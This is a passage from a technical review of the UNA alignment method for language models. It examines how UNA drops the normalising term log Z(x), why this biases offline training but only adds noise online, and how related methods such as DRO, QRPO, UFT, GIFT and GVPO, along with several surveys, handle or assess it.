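None of this has to show up in the training loss. A long response has a minuscule initial probability, and HelpSteer2 supplies only two per prompt, so the policy can make both 740,000 times as probable by taking probability from responses that aren't in the dataset. The conflict is easy to see in the two-response example because there are no other responses to take probability from. On real data, the offset affects which observed responses gain probability and how much the unobserved ones lose, but the offline loss doesn't measure the second effect.

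### Fresh responses

Online UNA is different, because the policy being trained writes the responses, and a step on the unscaled squared error is then 2β times the ordinary KL-penalised policy gradient. Adding an offset c(x) to every reward for a prompt then changes the average step by

2β · c(x) · Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x)

The sum equals the gradient of Σ_y π_θ(y|x), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The offset's contribution to the gradient therefore averages to zero, including when the offset is β log Z(x).

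In the two-response example, the average online step in p is proportional to

1 − log 2p + log 2(1 − p)

which is zero at p ≈ 0.731, the RLHF optimum. Adding 1 to both rewards adds 1 to this expression and takes 1 away. The offline fit lacks this cancellation because it weights the two responses by their shares of the dataset, where the online step weights them by p and 1 − p.

In online training, the offset left by the missing normalising term cancels only on average. In a finite batch, it still multiplies each response's gradient, and the contributions don't sum to exactly zero, so a large offset makes the steps noisy. UNA discards the value model that PPO uses to reduce this kind of noise.

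The cancellation also requires fresh responses, so it weakens if the trainer reuses a batch for several updates after the policy has moved. It requires unscaled rewards too, because an offset inside a sigmoid does not add the same amount to every error.

This weakens the paper's contrast between stable "supervised" training and unstable reinforcement learning. Offline UNA is ordinary supervised learning, and the missing term biases its result. Online UNA avoids the bias, at least with unscaled rewards, because its updates are policy-gradient updates. It may still be more stable than PPO in practice, but the proof gives no reason to expect that.

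*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* agrees that UNA's squared error replaces maximising a reward with matching a score, and criticises UNA because this puts a ceiling on the policy and gives up exploration. I think the ceiling is a weak objection, because RLHF doesn't push good responses up without limit either. Its KL penalty gives the optimum a finite log-ratio, equal to r/β − log Z(x). Offline UNA does lose exploration, since it trains only on responses in its dataset, but online UNA samples from the current policy, as PPO does.

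Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that the division between online and offline methods matters more in practice than the one between reinforcement and supervised learning, and UNA fits this view well.

### Other treatments of the term

Richemond and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published their method in May 2024, three months before UNA. It is called DRO (direct reward optimisation), and its loss is

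½ ( r(x, y) − V(x) − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) )²

averaged over a fixed dataset. V(x) is the output of a second network, which learns alongside the policy. Set V(x) to zero and the remainder is half of UNA's unscaled squared error. Richemond and colleagues prove that the loss has a unique minimum, at which the policy is RLHF's optimum and V(x) = β log Z(x), provided that the data cover every response the reference policy could write. The policy and V(x) can learn as two separate networks, with nothing in the training to enforce the mathematical link between them.

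They also bound the damage from a wrong V(x). The error in the policy's log-probabilities is at most 2/β times the largest value, over all responses, of

| ( V^π(x) − V(x) ) · ( 1 − π(y|x)/μ(y|x) ) |

where π is the policy that training arrives at, V^π is the best V(x) for that policy, and μ is the distribution that produced the responses. If V(x) is right, the left factor is zero. If the responses come from the policy itself, the right factor is zero. Offline UNA has neither protection.

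DRO requires an extra network, and one of its experiments gives a rough idea of how much that network helps. Using T5, an older family of Google language models, Richemond and colleagues compared their usual design with a variant that used a single value for a whole batch. After 10,000 training steps, a language model judge preferred the usual design to the starting model 76.6 per cent of the time, against 72.1 per cent for the variant. This is some evidence that sharing one offset makes results worse, but the experiment had no run with V(x) fixed at zero, which would have tested UNA's choice directly.

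DRO also contradicts the claim, in the introduction to UNA's 2025 version, that no earlier work trained on a prompt, a response and a score. DRO trains on exactly these triplets, with numerical rewards from the UltraFeedback dataset. The related-work section of the same version cites DRO but describes it as a method for binary data. Pointwise DPO, from December 2023, had also learned from single responses with binary or continuous labels.

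For thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, the closest precedent is Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, which appeared in April 2024. They studied binary cross-entropy on the same implicit reward, in other words UNA's BCE loss, and found a justification for it that has nothing to do with λ. Write u for the implicit reward of the liked response and v for that of the disliked one. The cross-entropy losses of the two responses add up to

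log( 1 + e^(v − u) + e^(−u) + e^v )

and DPO's loss is log(1 + e^(v − u)). The cross-entropy is always larger, so pushing it down also pushes down a ceiling on DPO's loss. This is a better argument for UNA's binary loss than the one in the UNA paper. It does assume that the liked and disliked responses belong to the same prompts, which holds in UNA's experiments, where the labels come from splitting up pairs. It wouldn't hold for feedback from a deployed model that is good at writing and bad at code. Jung and colleagues correct for that by reweighting the disliked examples, and UNA has no equivalent step.

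They also showed that the cross-entropy loss remains an upper bound on DPO's loss when a shift δ is subtracted from both implicit rewards, and that the bound is tightest when δis halfway between the two rewards. With unpaired data, they use one δ for the whole dataset, midway between the average implicit rewards of liked and disliked responses, and update it during training. In tests with two models on two preference datasets, plain cross-entropy did worse than DPO. Adding the shift improved it significantly in all four combinations of model and dataset, and made it better than DPO in two of them. Jung and colleagues had therefore already tested a loss very close to UNA's BCE loss, since plain cross-entropy was their baseline.

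Wang and colleagues single out a different predecessor, reward-aware preference optimization, which NVIDIA published in 2024. In the 2025 version of their paper, they describe it as using a KL divergence to shrink the difference between a predicted reward and one assigned by humans or AI, and call it closer to UNA's idea than the other methods they review.

When a dataset has two scored responses per prompt, there is a simpler way out. REBEL, another method from 2024, fits the difference between two implicit rewards to the difference between the two explicit ones. Z(x) cancels as it does in DPO, and the size of the gap survives. HelpSteer2 has the pairs that this requires, so UNA's own score experiments could have used it. (GIFT, a later follow-up to UNA, cancels the term as well.)

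The most direct solution, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025), came after UNA. It keeps the regression on single responses but changes the reward so that Z(x) is known exactly. Estimating Z(x) from samples is impractical because it is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, and when β is small, a few very rare, very good responses dominate that average. Matrenok et al. calculate that for normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples.

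Their method, QRPO, therefore replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If the original rewards can be treated as continuous, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the reference policy's responses, so for every prompt

Z = β( e^(1/β) − 1 )

The loss subtracts β log Z from the quantile and fits the implicit reward to the result. When the rewards take only a few values, as with a thumbs up or down, the quantiles are not evenly spread and this formula doesn't hold, so QRPO needs a separate estimate of Z. QRPO also requires generating and scoring reference responses for each prompt beforehand, and Matrenok and colleagues report that larger sets give better results. On LeetCode programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with QRPO passed 32.7 per cent of tests on average,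 against 30.2 for DPO and 26.1 for REBEL.

QRPO's formula gives a sense of how far UNA's targets are from calibrated ones. With β = 0.03, a response at a quantile of about 0.89 should keep the same probability as under the reference policy. Only responses better than roughly nine tenths of what the reference policy writes should become more probable, and even the best should do so by a factor of no more than about 33. The comparison is loose because the two methods use β on different reward scales, but with the same β, UNA's target for a response that scores 0.6 is an increase by a factor of 740,000.

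## Uptake: follow-up papers, surveys and code

Zhichao Wang, the first author of UNA, has built two more methods on it. UFT extends the loss to supervised fine-tuning, and GIFT combines it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. One survey by other researchers has a separate section on UNA. Another, a 2026 survey organised around types of feedback, does not include it.

### UFT

Training on feedback can damage what a model learned during supervised fine-tuning, so UFT (Unified Fine-Tuning) merges the two stages. It gives each example answer from the fine-tuning data a score of 1, the highest possible, and adds it to the scored responses used for feedback training. UNA's loss trains the model on the combined dataset. UFT first appeared in October 2024, and Wang and colleagues revised it in May 2026.

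For the main experiment, they trained Mistral 7B and Qwen 32B on a mixture of 20,000 examples from UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, and 20,000 from HelpSteer2. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the UltraChat examples followed by DPO, KTO or UNA on HelpSteer2. The table shows the average score over the six tests in each of two Hugging Face leaderboards, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers against those of a fixed reference model.

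| Training | Mistral, newer board | Mistral, older board | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, newer board | Qwen, older board | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.61 | 60.93 | 0.31 | 47.81 | 77.38 | 8.47 |
| SFT | 29.87 | 63.17 | 8.07 | 48.88 | 77.91 | 8.34 |
| SFT, then DPO | 29.09 | 62.84 | 1.05 | 49.24 | 77.48 | 9.83 |
| SFT, then KTO | 28.85 | 63.23 | 0.64 | 50.27 | 77.71 | 10.17 |
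| SFT, then UNA | 29.16 | 63.02 | 1.34 | 51.13 | 79.58 | 13.75 |
| UFT | 32.81 | 64.34 | 8.28 | 52.39 | 80.29 | 13.79 |

(In the paper, three of the Qwen rows for the newer leaderboard have Mistral's name on them, which looks like a copying slip.)

UNA beats DPO and KTO in all three columns on Qwen. On Mistral, it leads DPO by 0.07 points on the newer leaderboard, which is too small a difference to be meaningful, and KTO is ahead on the older leaderboard.

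Most of the larger gaps on the newer leaderboard come from one test, IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. On Qwen, UNA's total score over the six tests is 11.4 points higher than DPO's, and IFEval accounts for 9.9 of those points. On Mistral, UFT's total is 21.9 points higher than that of SFT followed by UNA, with 19.2 points coming from IFEval.

The Mistral comparison probably makes UFT look better than it is. The model scores 8.07 on AlpacaEval after SFT alone, but 1.34 or lower after adding any of the three feedback methods. Its average answer length grows from 908 to roughly 5,000 or 6,000, close to the base model's 6,554, so the feedback training seems to have undone much of the SFT. Wang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, a loss of ability caused by training on feedback. But poorly chosen settings for the feedback stage could also cause such a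 drop, and on Qwen all three methods raised the AlpacaEval score.

The UFT paper also compares UFT with SFT on the UltraChat examples alone, and the results are close. Mistral averages 30.09 with UFT and 29.87 with SFT on the newer leaderboard; Qwen averages 48.71 and 48.88. According to the text, UFT wins 10 of 14 tests on Qwen, but the paper's tables show seven wins, two ties and five losses.

The paper attributes UFT's advantage to a KL term that keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss for an example answer has no such term and falls as the policy moves away from the reference policy on that answer.

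A last experiment kept the 20,000 HelpSteer2 examples and varied the number of UltraChat examples from 16,000 to 260,000. As that number grew, the IFEval score moved between about 42 and 47 with no trend, while the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 56.7 to 50.2. For TruthfulQA, the proportion of scored feedback seems to matter more than the total amount of data.

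The pointwise DPO paper had already put human demonstrations and feedback into one framework before UFT merged the two stages. UFT does not cite that paper.

The paper links to a GitHub repository called UFT-UNA. An existing DPO implementation needs few additions to support offline UNA, since both losses use the same log-probabilities from the policy and the reference policy.

### GIFT

UNA presents a proof that yields an implicit reward without log Z(x). Wang (2025), in *GIFT* (Group-relative Implicit Fine-Tuning), describes the same step more plainly, as dropping the term. GIFT then removes the term properly with a method from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to a prompt and rates each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average.

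GIFT does this to both rewards. For the implicit one, it computes

( log-ratio of the response − group mean ) / group standard deviation

DPO's full reward formula multiplies the log-ratio by β and adds β log Z(x). All the responses in a group answer the same prompt, so the added term is the same for each and subtracting the mean removes it. The factor β cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction. The loss is the mean squared difference between the standardised implicit and explicit rewards.

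Wang gives a worked example in which a prompt has only three responses, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and log-ratios of −1, 0 and 1. Both sets standardise to −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the loss is zero. The trained policy gives each response a probability of one third, which is impossible with these log-ratios because the reference policy's probabilities would add up to about 1.36. UNA's proof omits the same condition, that probabilities must add up to 1. The error is harmless here because adding 0.31 to every log-ratio makes the reference probabilities add up to 1 without changing the standardised values.

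Log-ratios of −2, 0 and 2 fit these rewards equally well because GIFT's loss cancels β. Wang proves that the loss is zero exactly when the policy is, for each prompt, the one that RLHF would reach with some β, which can take any value and differ between prompts. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't determine how far the policy drifts from the reference policy, which Wang lists as a limitation. The paper calls β "prompt-adaptive", but its value for each prompt only reflects where training stopped.

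Wang tested GIFT against GRPO by training two Qwen2.5 models with the same reward model:

| Model and method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | 35.33 | 38.25 | 2,203 |
| 7B, GIFT | 48.77 | 72.43 | 4,291 |
| 32B, GRPO | 53.13 | 60.77 | 2,369 |
| 32B, GIFT | 61.43 | 78.53 | 3,327 |

GIFT's answers are 95 per cent longer than GRPO's at 7B and 40 per cent longer at 32B. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers. Length control corrects for this statistically, but the correction here has to be large. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as judge, GIFT's style-corrected score is 15.3 against GRPO's 7.7 at 32B, but 3.0 against 3.2 at 7B. The 32B gain therefore looks more solid than the 7B one. Part of the extra length may come from GIFT's loss, which sums the log-ratio over all the tokens in a response.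 Wang notes that this implicitly favours longer responses.

On mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer, GIFT learned faster than GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO. In the runs on competition problems, the other three methods had no penalty for drifting from the reference policy, while GIFT's loss always involves that policy. That comparison therefore can't separate the effect of matching rewards from the effect of using a reference policy.

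GIFT does not include UNA among its baselines. It classifies UNA as an offline method that lacks exploration, although Wang and colleagues had presented online UNA as a replacement for PPO. A run of online UNA would have shown how much the standardising contributes. In theory, when the responses are fresh and the rewards unscaled, the missing term only adds noise, so the main benefit of standardising should be steadier updates.

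Group Variance Policy Optimization (GVPO), from April 2025, took nearly the same approach six months before GIFT, which does not cite it. GVPO subtracts the group mean from both rewards, which is enough to cancel log Z(x), and fits one set of differences to the other. It does not divide by the standard deviation, so β keeps its usual role and the optimum is the RLHF policy for that β. GVPO therefore corrects UNA with a smaller change than GIFT does, keeping the squared error and β and removing only the offset.

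### Proximalized preference optimization

Like UNA, the method in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) is designed to handle pairwise, binary and scalar feedback, but it was motivated by a different fault in DPO. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so training can lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response as long as that difference grows. Probability then shifts to responses that nobody has judged. Guo and colleagues call this likelihood underdetermination.

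The PRO paper shows that DPO's loss splits into parts, one of which is an oversimplified regulariser (a term that restrains the policy). PRO uses an efficient approximation of the full regulariser instead, and the paper reports that it consistently beats existing methods on all three kinds of feedback.

UNA's score loss also removes this freedom, but more crudely. It gives each response its own target, so the loss rises if the two log-ratios fall together. PRO uses the regulariser instead and needs no fixed targets for pairs.

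### Surveys

In their survey of post-training, Wang and colleagues group UNA with KTO and DRO as methods that learn from single responses. They write that UNA improves on KTO with binary feedback and outperforms both DPO and KTO with score-based feedback. Their UFT results are more mixed, at least on Mistral.

The same survey also reports a result less favourable to UNA, though it doesn't make the connection. LiPO, which introduces a method for learning from ranked lists of responses, compares several losses on the same implicit reward. Of the losses applied to individual responses, squared error came last and a sigmoid loss second to last, both behind the pairwise logistic loss that DPO uses. They closely resemble UNA's losses for scores and binary labels, respectively. However, LiPO's data had several responses to each prompt, which suits losses that compare responses, so the ranking is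 only weak evidence of how these losses perform when feedback comes one response at a time.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, by Saksham Sahai Srivastava and Vaneet Aggarwal, neither of whom co-wrote UNA, lists UNA with DPO and GRPO among the advanced approaches it covers. They recommend UNA for combining binary flags with numerical grades, particularly in online training, where the kind of feedback may depend on which annotators or automatic checkers are available. One of their objections is that a supervised loss is poor at finding new solutions, and they use this point to introduce outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a correct final answer by any route.

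That objection is hard to reconcile with the recommendation for online use, where the policy can find new solutions whatever loss it trains on. GIFT's results on mathematics are some evidence that a regression loss can learn from such discoveries. The survey's concern about good responses that are improbable under the reference policy is harder to dismiss online, because a policy that starts as a copy of the reference will rarely write them. This concern applies to GRPO and PPO too.

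*One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025) sets out to unify reinforcement learning methods with simpler ones. Among the simpler methods, it discusses DPO, KTO and contrastive preference learning, but not UNA. Cai argues that the reward in these losses is the label, +1 or −1, rather than the log-ratio, because swapping the labels on the good and bad responses reverses the direction of training. In Cai's account, the log-ratio only sets how strongly each example counts, and an example counts less once the model has learned it.

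UNA's cross-entropy loss fits this reading because the label alone sets the direction of each update. The score loss doesn't fit, because the log-ratio determines the direction of the update as well as its size. For example, the score loss pushes a response with a score of 0.6 up until σ(r_θ) passes 0.6, then pushes it down.

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a survey from August 2026, covers the subject named in UNA's later title. It sorts methods by the feedback they use and gives KTO as its example for binary labels. It does not cite UNA among its 140 references. The survey favours papers from leading conferences and established institutions and widely cited preprints, so the omission reflects UNA's standing more than a judgment of the method.

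Using HelpSteer3, a successor to the dataset in UNA's experiments, that survey also measured how much each kind of feedback helps predict which of two responses most annotators preferred. A single annotator's choice carried most of the information, and the numerical score added only a little. It is hard for scores to do well on this test because the target is itself a choice between two responses, so the size of a preference matters less than it would in training on scores directly.

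The survey's other warning, that annotators use rating scales inconsistently, is more of a problem for UNA. One person's 3 may be another's 4. A method that compares two ratings by the same annotator can cancel some of that difference, but UNA fits each rating as given.
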